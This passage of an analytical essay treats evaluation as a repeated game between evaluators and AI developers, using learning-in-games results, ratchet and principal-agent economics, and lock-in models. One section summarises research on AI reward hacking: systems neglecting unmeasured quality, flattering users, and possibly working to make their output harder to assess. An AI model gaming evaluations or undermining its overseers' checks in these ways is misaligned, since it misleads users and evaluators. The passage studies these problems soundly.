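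The model treats the people as a single player who considers how their joint behaviour will affect the next refit. Drivers who log off together come close to this. One loan applicant among thousands hardly affects the next classifier, and so has little reason to game the current one less for the sake of a better rule later.

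## Endless cycles between opposed learners

A large AI developer, unlike a single loan applicant, can affect an evaluator's next test, which in turn affects what the developer does next. A contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss is a *zero-sum game*. Many standard learning methods never converge when they are used against each other in such a game.

Suppose an evaluator has two checks, A and B, and uses one of them to score each new model. The developer has time to game only one. If it games the one the evaluator uses, the developer gains 1 and the evaluator loses 1; otherwise, the payoffs are reversed. This game is called matching pennies. The examiner and student who kept switching between two chapters were playing a version of it, and the bank's Perceptron went through a similar cycle.

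Both sides can protect themselves by choosing at random. If the evaluator uses A with probability *p* and the developer games A with probability *q*, the developer gains (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) per round on average. At *p* = ½ this is zero whatever the developer does, but at *p* = 0.6 a developer who always games A gains 0.2 per round. The same reasoning applies to *q*, so the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each side picks A half the time. The economist Edward Kane claimed, by contrast, that there is no equilibrium between banks and their regulators.

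The evaluator should use two checks unequally if gaming one does more harm than gaming the other. Suppose gaming A successfully earns the developer 3, gaming B successfully earns it 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The evaluator should use A a quarter of the time, because gaming either check then earns 0.75 on average. Using each check half the time would let the developer earn an average of 1.5 by gaming A. Dropping A would let it earn 1 by gaming B, so A is worth keeping even though it is the weaker check.

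### Circling the equilibrium

Learning to play the equilibrium is harder than calculating it. Let *x* = 2*p* − 1 and *y* = 2*q* − 1, so that *x* shows how far the evaluator leans towards check A and *y* shows how far the developer does, each from −1 to 1. In the first version of the game, the developer's gain is then *x* × *y*, and the equilibrium is at zero for both. The developer increases its gain by raising *y* when *x* is positive and lowering *y* when *x* is negative. The evaluator reduces that gain by lowering *x* when *y* is positive and raising *x* when *y* is negative.

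If both sides adjust continuously, *x* changes at the rate −*y* and *y* at the rate *x*. The point (*x*, *y*) moves in a circle around the equilibrium because *x*² changes at a rate of twice the evaluator's gain, −*xy*, and *y*² at a rate of twice the developer's gain, *xy*. These gains cancel, so *x*² + *y*², the squared distance from the equilibrium, stays the same.

Revisions come in steps, however. If both sides move at once with steps of size η, the new values are *x* − η*y* and *y* + η*x*, and the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1 + η² with each step. This happens because each step follows the tangent of the circle and so ends slightly outside it. If the two sides take turns, the developer responds to the evaluator's new *x* instead of the old one. The quantity *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* then stays constant, and the two sides circle for ever at nearly the same distance.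 *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves that turn-taking has this effect in larger games too, provided that the steps are not too big.

The table shows distances from the equilibrium for η = 0.1, starting at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and ignoring the limits on *x* and *y*:

| Steps | Both at once: latest | Both at once: average | Taking turns: latest | Taking turns: average |
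| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 2.70 | 0.12 | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Averaging the learners' choices helps only if those choices stay within bounds. When both learners move at once, the average approaches the equilibrium for about 200 steps, then follows the choices as they spiral outwards. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove that the average converges when the learners take turns but diverges when they take simultaneous steps of fixed size.

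Shrinking the steps brings the average close to the equilibrium, but not the latest choice. If the step in round *t* is 0.1/√*t*, then after a million rounds of simultaneous updates the latest choice is about 7% farther from the equilibrium than at the start, while the average is within about 0.01 of it.

### Why play keeps returning to its start

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that a family of learning methods called *follow the regularized leader* cycles like this. Each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, and chooses the mix with the highest total after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few options. One penalty gives a form of gradient ascent. Another gives *multiplicative weights*, which raises an option's probability by a percentage that depends on how well it has just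 done.

The theorem applies to two players who adjust continuously in a zero-sum game. The game must have an equilibrium in which both players use every option with positive probability. The penalties must be smooth and strictly convex, but the players may use different ones. From almost every starting point, play then returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This is called *Poincaré recurrence*, after Henri Poincaré, who found the general principle in 1890 while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity.

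The proof tracks a set of starting points as they move, where each point represents how far each option's total is ahead or behind. The rate at which an option's lead grows depends on the opponent's mix and not on the player's own totals, so the set can change shape but not volume. A conserved quantity keeps all the leads bounded. Because the set keeps its volume while moving in a bounded space, it must eventually overlap regions it has already occupied.

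For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the conserved quantity is equivalent to the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*). Suppose the evaluator starts at *p* = 50% and the developer at *q* = 90%, so the product is 0.0225. Whenever the developer is at 50%, the evaluator must be at 10% or 90%. They can never both be at 50%, because the product would then be 0.0625.

All the while, each player's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, faster than the usual 1/√*t*.

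If no equilibrium uses every option, play gradually abandons the options that no equilibrium uses. Suppose the evaluator adds a check C, under which the developer loses 0.5 whether it games A or B. No mix of A and B guarantees the evaluator more than zero, so the evaluator should always use C. By Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem, the weight on A and B shrinks toward zero and the switching between checks ends. A new check that works against only some kinds of gaming may instead join the mix and add another option to the cycle.

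In practice, a developer changes a model's parameters and has only indirect control over which check it games. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies zero-sum games in which players' parameters pass through smooth functions before they enter the game. It finds that cycles still occur, but that from some starting points play stops where a function is flat, even though it hasn't reached an equilibrium of the underlying game. An evaluator could easily mistake this standstill for success.

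### How to stop the cycle

One remedy, the *extragradient* method, has both sides look one step ahead. Each works out where an ordinary step would take both of them, and then takes its real step from the original position, using the slope at the place it looked ahead to. In the *x* × *y* game this gives

new *x* = *x* − η*y* − η²*x*

new *y* = *y* + η*x* − η²*y*

The last term in each line pulls play towards the equilibrium at zero, although neither learner's update requires its location. Gidel and colleagues show that, with step size η, every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. Reducing the distance a hundredfold takes 926 steps with η = 0.1 and 45 with η = 0.5. Steps of size 1 or more do not reduce the distance.

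*Optimistic* methods achieve much the same with less computation by extrapolating the latest change in slope. They use twice the latest slope minus the one before, so they need only one new slope per step. Gidel and colleagues tested averaging and look-ahead methods on image generators, which learn to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, will classify as real. Standard measures of image quality improved by 4–6%.

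In that case, a single developer controls both networks, but an evaluator can't make its opponent look ahead. If only the evaluator looks ahead, it responds to the developer's next move. This has the same effect as taking turns, so the two keep cycling.

In this game, the evaluator can stop the cycle on its own by adding a pull towards fixed reference weights to each of its updates. With simultaneous steps, the pull has to be stronger than the step size, η. If η is 0.1, the pull is 0.2 and the evaluator's reference is *x* = 1, play settles at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.2. The evaluator reaches its equilibrium weights even though its reference was as far from them as possible.

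Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, apply such a pull to both sides. They measure the result by the *duality gap*, the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response. In matching pennies, the gap is |*x*| + |*y*|. With continuous updates and a pull of strength μ, play settles exponentially fast at a point where the gap is at most 2μ. To remove the remaining error, Abe and colleagues periodically reset the references to the current mixes. In the *x* × *y* game with μ = 0.1, each reset brings the resting point about ten times closer to the equilibrium.

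Each side can also play the average itself. Cai and colleagues have each side run a no-regret method in the background and play the average of that method's recommendations. To update the background method, a side needs to know how that method would have done against the opponent's latest recommendation, which the opponent never played. When payoffs are linear, it can calculate this from the change in the averages. For example, if the opponent's average lean was 0.5 after four rounds and 0.4 after five, the fifth recommendation was 5 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. If the background method is optimistic and both sides follow the procedure, the duality gap of actual play shrinks in proportion to (log *d*)/*T*, where *d* is the number of options and *T* the number of rounds.

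### Methods that remember too much

Optimistic multiplicative weights has some of the best known regret guarantees, and play eventually converges, but convergence can take extremely long. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, construct a game for any small number δ in which each player has two options. After 1/δ rounds, the duality gap can still be as large as a constant independent of δ. So no convergence rate based only on the number of options and rounds can hold for every game.

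In this game's equilibrium, one player uses its first option almost all the time, with probability 1/(1 + δ). While that option is doing better, its probability soon gets close to 1, but its lead in the running total keeps growing. When the second option becomes better, it has to make up that whole lead before the player's choices change noticeably. Meanwhile, the opponent keeps moving and overshoots the equilibrium.

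An evaluator who ranks checks by their all-time record would have the same problem. A check that was one point better than the alternative in each of 1,000 rounds would stay in first place through nearly 1,000 rounds of being one point worse. Refitting to all past outcomes reduced the swings of a self-defeating prediction, but it can prolong swings against an opponent who is also learning.

Optimistic gradient steps don't have this problem. An option's probability can't rise above 1, so once it gets there the method doesn't accumulate any further lead for that option. The method's duality gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T* in every game with a given number of options.

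The slower method's bad rounds are common enough to slow the fall in its average gap. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, prove that no general guarantee for the average gap over *T* rounds can shrink faster than 1/log *T*. At that rate, halving the gap means squaring the number of rounds, for example from a thousand to a million. In two-option games whose equilibrium mixes both options, the gap in the best single round is guaranteed to shrink much faster, like *T*^(−1/6), but a player would have to recognise that round to use it.

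### What each side can see

These convergence rates assume that each side learns what all of its options would have earned, but a developer often sees only its own score. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove that with such limited feedback, the last iterate (the choices in force) converges more slowly than the average. The gap for the average can shrink like *T*^(−1/2), but no method can guarantee with high probability that the gap for the last iterate shrinks faster than *T*^(−1/4).

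An opponent close to equilibrium reveals very little about the game. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both of the developer's options have the same expected payoff. When the evaluator is a distance δ from equilibrium, a feature of the game of size ε changes the developer's payoffs by only about δε, and telling that change from noise takes about 1/(δε)² rounds. If the evaluator stayed far from equilibrium, about 1/ε² rounds would be enough. But if the evaluator must also play within ε of equilibrium, δ is about ε and the developer needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds.

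A guarantee that covers only the expected gap can be stronger, because it allows occasional bad rounds for exploration. Exploring in a share *s* of the rounds adds about *s* to the expected gap and leaves an error of about 1/√(*sT*). The two are equal when *s* is *T*^(−1/3), which is also the best possible rate.

Researchers have only recently reached these limits. The best high-probability method in 2023 had a rate of *T*^(−1/8), at which a tenfold improvement takes 100 million times as many rounds. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that attains *T*^(−1/4) at every round, apart from logarithmic factors. The method uses a penalty that grows without bound as any option's probability approaches zero, so no option is ever dropped entirely.

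Seeing the opponent's choices makes a large difference, because both sides can then estimate the payoff of every combination separately. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to reduce the gap to about *d*²/√*T*. Its method beat five others in simulations of two security games, each lasting 10 million rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the bound to about √(*d*/*T*), which no method can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. With ten options, the tighter bound cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a given gap by a factor of about 1,000.

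| What each side sees | Guaranteed gap shrinks like | A tenfold cut takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What every option would have earned | 1/*T* | 10 times as many rounds |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's choice | *T*^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Only its own payoff (expected gap) | *T*^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Only its own payoff (with high probability) | *T*^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |

No method that uses only slopes can do better than the first row. Whether other methods can is still an open question, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026).

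These results support openness, since an evaluator and a developer would learn faster if each disclosed afterwards which check it had used or gamed. Even then, learning would take far too many rounds for benchmarks that people revise. With two options per side and 95% confidence, the first phase in Zhang's formulas lasts at least 4.8 million rounds, after which the guaranteed gap is 1 out of a possible 2. The method probably needs fewer rounds in practice, but *Adversarial NLI* had only three. Two AI systems playing each other in simulation could complete millions.

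### When interests overlap

Evaluators and developers are rarely complete opponents. Both lose if nobody trusts the scores, and work aimed at passing a check often improves the ability the check is supposed to measure. But partly shared interests don't necessarily end the cycle.

Suppose the developer's payoff is still *xy*, but the evaluator's is −(1 − *c*)*xy*, because some of the work aimed at a check is also useful to the evaluator. With continuous updates and *c* below 1, *x*² + (1 − *c*)*y*² stays constant, so play follows an ellipse for ever. Even at *c* = 0.9, a lap takes only about three times as long as at *c* = 0. Mertikopoulos and colleagues' theorem covers this case, because it still holds when each player's payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant. Above *c* = 1, the evaluator wants the developer to work on the check that counts. Both then move to the same check, and the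 starting point determines which one.

If lopsided weights or lopsided training leave both sides worse off, both have an interest in balance. That interest pulls play towards the centre, so it spirals inwards instead of cycling endlessly.

A contest can also produce progress and cycling together. Suppose a developer releases models P, Q and R in that order, and judges compare them in pairs. The table shows the margin, in points, by which the model in each row beats the model in each column:

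| | P | Q | R | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The averages serve as skill ratings. If only skill mattered, Q would beat P by 2 points, R would beat Q by 2, and R would beat P by 4. Subtracting these margins from the real ones leaves Q beating P by 3, R beating Q by 3, and P beating R by 3, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any such table can be split in only one way into a *transitive* part, made up of rating differences, and a *cyclic* part, in which every model's margins average zero.

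A developer who compared each release only with the previous one would report two gains of 5 points, but only 2 points of each would come from improved skill. If the ratings were all equal, every release could beat the one before it without any progress.

Balduzzi and colleagues used this split in 2019 to study how AI systems learn by playing against one another. In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, with skill along the axis and the amount of cycling as the width. Cycling is greatest at middling skill and decreases towards the best play. If contests over measures have this shape, cycling could fade as both sides improve, but this is conjecture, because the proposal was about a different kind of game.

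The ratings also depend on which rivals the table includes. If it contained two more copies of P, Q's average would rise to 2 and R's would fall to 1.6, so the older model would look better. Without a cyclic part, extra copies could not change the order.

Similar arithmetic works for models and successive versions of a benchmark. The owner has to score every model on every version, including new models on retired versions and old models on new ones. A model's average across versions then reflects its general ability, and an unusually high score on the version it was developed for suggests that it has adapted to that version. An owner who tests only the latest models on the latest version can't separate general ability from adaptation.

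## Contracts and quotas rewritten after performance is seen

People who expect a revision can prepare for it. Economists study this with the *principal-agent* model, in which a principal, such as an employer or a regulator, pays an agent to produce a result. The principal can't see how hard the agent works, so the contract ties pay to something visible, such as output. Output also depends on luck, and agents who dislike risk want compensation for bearing it. Here the contract is the measure, and each round of revision consists of a new contract and the agent's response.

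### When good work raises the next target

When a Soviet factory met its target, planners raised the target for later years, which gave the manager a reason to hold back output. This is the ratchet effect, which Bhaskar (2014) describes as one of the earliest problems noted in modern incentive theory.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a manager who weighs today's bonus against tougher targets later. In a simple version, the manager gains *b* for each unit above the target and loses *b* for each unit below it. Every year the planner closes a fraction λ of the gap between the target and actual output:

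next target = target + λ × (output − target)

An extra unit this year earns *b*. It also raises next year's target by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. These increases add up to exactly one unit, so the manager eventually pays back the whole bonus and gains only from the delay. At an interest rate of *r* a year, the repayments are worth *b*λ/(*r* + λ) today, so the extra unit is really worth

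*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

Suppose *b* is 6, the interest rate is 10% and the planner closes half of the gap each year. An extra unit is then worth 1 to the manager instead of 6. If producing *y* units costs the manager *y*²/2 in effort, the manager makes one unit a year, compared with six under a fixed target. The target starts at 0, rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the next three years, and approaches 1. The plan matches output more closely every year, but the planner cannot tell from the record that the factory could make six units.

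Output rises to three units if the planner adjusts more slowly, closing only a tenth of the gap each year. A more patient manager produces less, because future targets matter more to them. At an interest rate of 2% and the original adjustment rate, output falls to 0.23 units. A planner who keeps the formula can restore full output by raising the bonus, from 6 to 36 in the first example, but has to know the manager's interest rate to set it correctly.

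Past performance can also count in the agent's favour, as when investors choose a fund by its recent returns. Lagziel and Lehrer (2023), in *Performance Cycles*, prove that if pay depends on the sum of the last two periods' output, with diminishing returns, effort swings above and below a stable level while converging to it. The agent works less after a good period than after a bad one because extra output then adds less to pay. With quadratic costs and rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, output that starts at 15 could go 15, 8.0, 10.8, 9.7, 10.1 on its way to 10. If pay instead depends on the whole record, with older results counting for less, output approaches its stable level without swings.

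### Able agents who pass for less able ones

Weitzman's planner follows a fixed formula. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, object that planners usually revise as they see fit. In their model, the planner doesn't know how productive a factory is, learns about this from its first-year output, and then sets a new scheme.

Suppose that producing *y* units costs a less able factory *y*²/2 and an able one *y*²/4. The planner pays 4 for every unit above a quota of 2. A less able factory makes four units and earns 8, which just covers its cost. An able factory would make eight units, earn 24 and keep a profit of 8. But a planner who sees eight units knows that the factory is able, and can raise the quota to 4, which leaves it no profit in the second year. If the able factory makes only four units at first, the planner takes it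 for a less able one and leaves the quota alone:

| Able factory's first-year output | Profit, year 1 | Profit, year 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 units | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 units | 4 | 8 | 12 |

An able factory profits from imitating a less able one as long as it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. If it values both years equally, the planner would have to raise the first-year bonus from 4 to about 5.7 to make imitation unprofitable. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner's best first-year scheme may be so demanding that less able factories produce nothing, because an able factory would then have to produce nothing to pass for one of them.

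A planner who knows this will suspect that some of the factories making four units are able. In the full model, this suspicion leads the planner to set a lower second-year bonus, which makes imitation less profitable. Over a range of first-year bonuses, imitation is then profitable if no able factory does it but not if all do, so able factories imitate only some of the time. The planner identifies the able factories that don't imitate and stays unsure about the rest.

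When there are only two kinds of factory, a high enough bonus gets a factory to reveal its true ability. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove that this fails when ability varies continuously. They study a regulator who covers a firm's costs, rewards it for keeping them low, and can't commit to next year's scheme. No first-year scheme gets every type of firm to reveal itself. If a firm imitates one whose costs are higher by a small amount *d*, its choice is still close to its best one, so it loses only in proportion to *d*². The next year, it saves effort in proportion to *d* because the regulator believes it is less efficient than it is. For small enough *d*, the gain is larger than the loss.

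If firms differ only a little, the regulator's best simple scheme is a single cost target for all of them. This doesn't necessarily reduce total effort. With quadratic effort costs and evenly spread abilities, Laffont and Tirole find that average first-year effort is the same as under a regulator who can commit. But the least efficient firms now work hardest and the efficient ones put in less effort, so average effort alone would not reveal the ratchet effect.

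### What a promise not to revise is worth

If the planner could promise to keep the quota at 2 for both years, the able factory would make eight units each year. Without the promise, it makes four and then eight. The planner would pay 48 instead of 32 for the four extra units, so the promise is worthwhile if each unit is worth more than 4. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator who can commit offers the same scheme twice and ignores what the first year revealed, so the ratchet effect disappears.

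The planner will want to break the promise, because after seeing eight units in the first year, it could raise the quota and save 8 without losing any output. Governments also can't bind their successors, and a contract can't anticipate every new task or technology. But some promises seem believable. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) found no ratchet effect among senior managers even though good results raised their targets. This finding was clearest where firms could credibly make long-term commitments.

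Commitment may matter less when there is no private information. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that in such settings, under certain conditions, a principal whose payments can depend on past behaviour does as well without commitment as with it. If payments don't depend on past behaviour and the principal is short-sighted, an agent can influence later decisions through its current actions, which sometimes benefits both.

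### Agents that only look back

Holding back for the sake of next year's target takes foresight. Many learning algorithms have none, because they simply favour whichever action would have earned the most so far. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, show how a principal can exploit such an agent by changing the contract. In their example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, who pays the agent a share of it, and the agent has three options:

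| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

A share of 1/3 is just enough to get medium effort, and 2/3 is just enough to get high effort. Either share leaves the principal with 1/3 per round, and no fixed share leaves more.

Over 1,000 rounds, the principal can instead pay slightly more than 2/3 for the first 500 and nothing after that. At the halfway point, medium and high effort both have a running total of about 83, compared with zero for no effort. Once pay stops, each round lowers the high-effort total by 1/2 and the medium-effort total by 1/6. The agent therefore switches to medium effort, whose total stays above zero until the end, and works unpaid for 500 rounds. The principal earns about 417 instead of 333, and the agent ends up with roughly nothing.

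Guruganesh and colleagues prove that if the principal pays only in shares, the best plan against such an agent is always to offer a constant share and then nothing. In some settings, both the principal and the agent earn far more under this plan than under the best fixed contract.

An agent can protect itself by checking, for each action, whether a different one would have been better in the rounds where it chose that action. In the second half of the example, it always chooses medium effort, though making no effort would have been better in every round. A learner that corrects this kind of mistake has no *swap regret*, and the principal gains nothing by changing the contract against such a learner.

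The principal also needs to know when the relationship will end. If it ended after 500 rounds, the principal would have earned no more than under a fixed contract. If it continued past round 1,000, the agent would soon stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the guaranteed advantage shrinks as the end becomes less certain. Most owners of benchmarks or targets would therefore find the strategy hard to use, because they rarely know how many rounds are left.

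*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) tests the principal's side with language models. The agent's options included a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.2 for mathematics problems. The principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes and settled on one close to the theoretical best. However, the agent had finished training and no longer adapted, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both sides keep learning.

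### Adding what the contract left out

A promise never to revise would also keep the contract's mistakes in place. Freixas and colleagues cite a result by the economist Bengt Holmström that, despite the ratchet effect, a revision procedure does better than a fixed scheme. Holmström's planner announces the procedure in advance, so the result supports predictable revision rather than revision at will.

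An owner could promise not to raise the target after good results but keep the right to change what counts toward it. Agents would then have no reason to hide their ability, but they would still have a reason to hide loopholes. Suppose an agent who uses a loophole fully gains 10 in one round, after which the owner notices and closes it, while an agent who uses it too little to attract attention gains 4 every round. Over three or more rounds, the second agent gains at least 12, so agents do better by using the loophole sparingly, and the owner learns of the flaw late or never.

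The *multitask* model describes what happens to effort when the owner does add something to the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for an hour of test preparation equals the value of that hour minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. Suppose an hour of preparation is worth 3 and an hour of other teaching is worth 4. If each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 1. If it displaces three quarters of an hour, the best bonus is zero, even though the test is perfectly accurate and basic skills are valuable.

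Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential, the agent can shift effort freely between tasks, and the agent will do some work without a bonus. They also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

The owner can also add tests. Suppose a teacher has 100 hours for four equally important skills, and results in each skill grow with the square root of the hours spent on it. The teacher cares about all four but gives a tested skill twice the weight of an untested one:

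| Skills tested | Hours on each tested skill | Hours on each untested skill | Total result, as a share of the best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 25 | 100% |
| 1 | 57 | 14 | 94.5% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 31 | 8 | 97.1% |
| 4 | 25 | – | 100% |

Each new test corrects the neglect of one skill and worsens the neglect of those still untested. The second test brings almost no overall improvement, and an owner who judged the policy at that point might give up too early. The additions reach the goal here because the list of skills is finite and the rewards match the skills' true importance. If the rewards overweighted one skill, testing all four would still leave too much time on it. (The first row looks so good only because the teacher works 100 hours regardless, which leaves out the usual reason for testing.)

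### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems whose work is evaluated on only some dimensions of quality. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all the dimensions according to a blend of the goal's weights and the evaluation's rewards. They prove that the system never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the goal requires, and typically puts in less, so the overall result is worse than it could be. Measured dimensions can also get too much effort. For example, if a reward model overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, the system flatters its users.

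The word "equilibrium" in Wang and Huang's title means that the system is already doing the best it can for itself under the given evaluation. Their proof covers one evaluation in one period, and they leave repeated interaction to future work, so it doesn't show that revision must fail. The teacher's first three rows with a test fit the theorem, and adding one more test still achieves the goal.

A second theorem concerns systems that use tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation team that runs five checks per tool covers at most 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls toward zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

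Their first theorem doesn't establish that lower coverage always means more distortion, so their conclusion that reward hacking must get worse without limit doesn't follow. For the teacher in the table, the loss is largest when about a third of the skills are tested. With one tested skill out of 100, the teacher spends only about four hours of 100 on it, and the loss is 0.5%. If the reward for that one test were 100 times as large, the loss would be about 80%. The harm from low coverage depends heavily on how strongly the owner rewards the covered part.

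Wang and Huang also argue that one overall score can't replace thousands of separate checks, because a single number controls only one direction of quality. But the goal in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions, and a score equal to that sum would lead to the ideal allocation. The difficulty is building a score that weights every dimension correctly, including those the evaluator can't see.

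All of this assumes that those being evaluated cannot weaken the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system will also spend effort making its work harder to assess. A weak system gains more from doing the work, but the gains from additional work shrink as capability grows, and at some point the system may gain more by weakening the evaluation. Beyond that point, a more capable system could even leave its owner worse off.

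Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this. The argument depends on the extra assumption that evaluations don't cover more of a system's work as the system becomes more capable, and they haven't shown that there is a single threshold. They also suggest that a capable system could degrade an evaluation faster than the evaluation's owner improves it, but a model with only one period can't compare those speeds because it includes neither.

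## Models in which early choices decide the result

If every revision is a contraction, the starting point stops mattering. Otherwise, history can have a permanent effect, for example when there is more than one stable point, when early accidents reinforce themselves, or when people respond to every measure they have faced instead of only the current one.

### Two stable points

Suppose a bank predicts what share of a town's firms will repay their loans. The higher the prediction, the better the terms it offers, and the more firms repay. If *p*(*x*) is the share that repays when the bank predicts *x*, retraining follows

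next prediction = *p*(current prediction)

A contraction can't have two stable points, because it would have to move them closer together, and stable points don't move. But there can be several if *p* is steep somewhere. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, use a function that is 0 at *x* = 0, 1 at *x* = 1, and in between

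*p*(*x*) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (1 − *x*)²))

| First prediction | Next predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.17, 0.11, 0.02, 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.28, 0.33, 0.45, 0.65, 0.87, 0.98 |

The tipping point is about 0.23. If the starting prediction is above that, retraining leads to a prediction of 1 and every firm repays. If it starts below, the prediction falls to 0 and no firm repays, so the final prediction is perfectly accurate in either case.

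The result depends on the updating method as well as the starting point. Suppose the bank instead moves in small steps towards whatever lowers its error after firms have responded. By my calculation from the same function, the tipping point is then about 0.40, so a bank that starts at 0.3 ends at 0, whereas it would have ended at 1 with ordinary retraining. The more sophisticated method does worse here because it minimizes prediction error, which is zero at both ends, and does not account for repayment. Dong and colleagues give conditions that identify a range of starting points guaranteed to lead close to a particular local optimum, but checking those conditions requires knowing how people would respond throughout that range.

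### Early accidents that reinforce themselves

A simple *Pólya urn* starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Any sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, whatever the order. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so every number of reds from 0 to *n* has the same probability, 1/(*n* + 1).

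The share of red balls always settles, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. Before the first draw, all final shares are equally likely, so a share between 0 and 10% is as likely as one between 45% and 55%. The first few draws largely determine the final share. If eight of the first ten are red, red has about a 97% chance of a permanent majority. Unlike the bank's predictions, the urn has no tipping point, because the expected share after the next draw always equals the current share.

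Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that economists call this kind of random limit "lock-in". A small change to the rule removes it. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, each colour's share approaches one half whatever the starting mix. But halving the expected imbalance takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. If each draw instead adds ten balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, it takes about 45 times as many. A small amount of support for a neglected option may therefore have very little effect within any useful time.

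In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) models two technologies competing for users who arrive in random order, half of whom prefer A and half B. Each adoption improves a technology for later users, which gives them a reason to follow the majority. Suppose people value their favourite at 1 unit more than the alternative, and each adoption adds 0.1. Once one technology leads by 11 users, which takes 121 users on average, everyone who arrives later chooses it. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would win, but not which. If adoption instead made a technology less attractive, for example by raising the price of its inputs, the two would share the market and the effects of arrival order would average out.

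Lock-in to a worse option can happen without an accident. Suppose developers choose between two benchmarks that become more useful as published results accumulate. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per user, while B is worth 9 and gains 0.3. The first developer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 users A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 39. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

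One of Arthur's examples is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop a typewriter's keys from jamming. The Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was reportedly 35% faster but never displaced it. According to a sceptical entry on FindLaw, a legal reference site, lock-in in this literature means being stuck with something bad, or at least shut out of something better. By that standard, a benchmark's long life isn't evidence of lock-in unless a better one was available.

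### When predictions decide where the data come from

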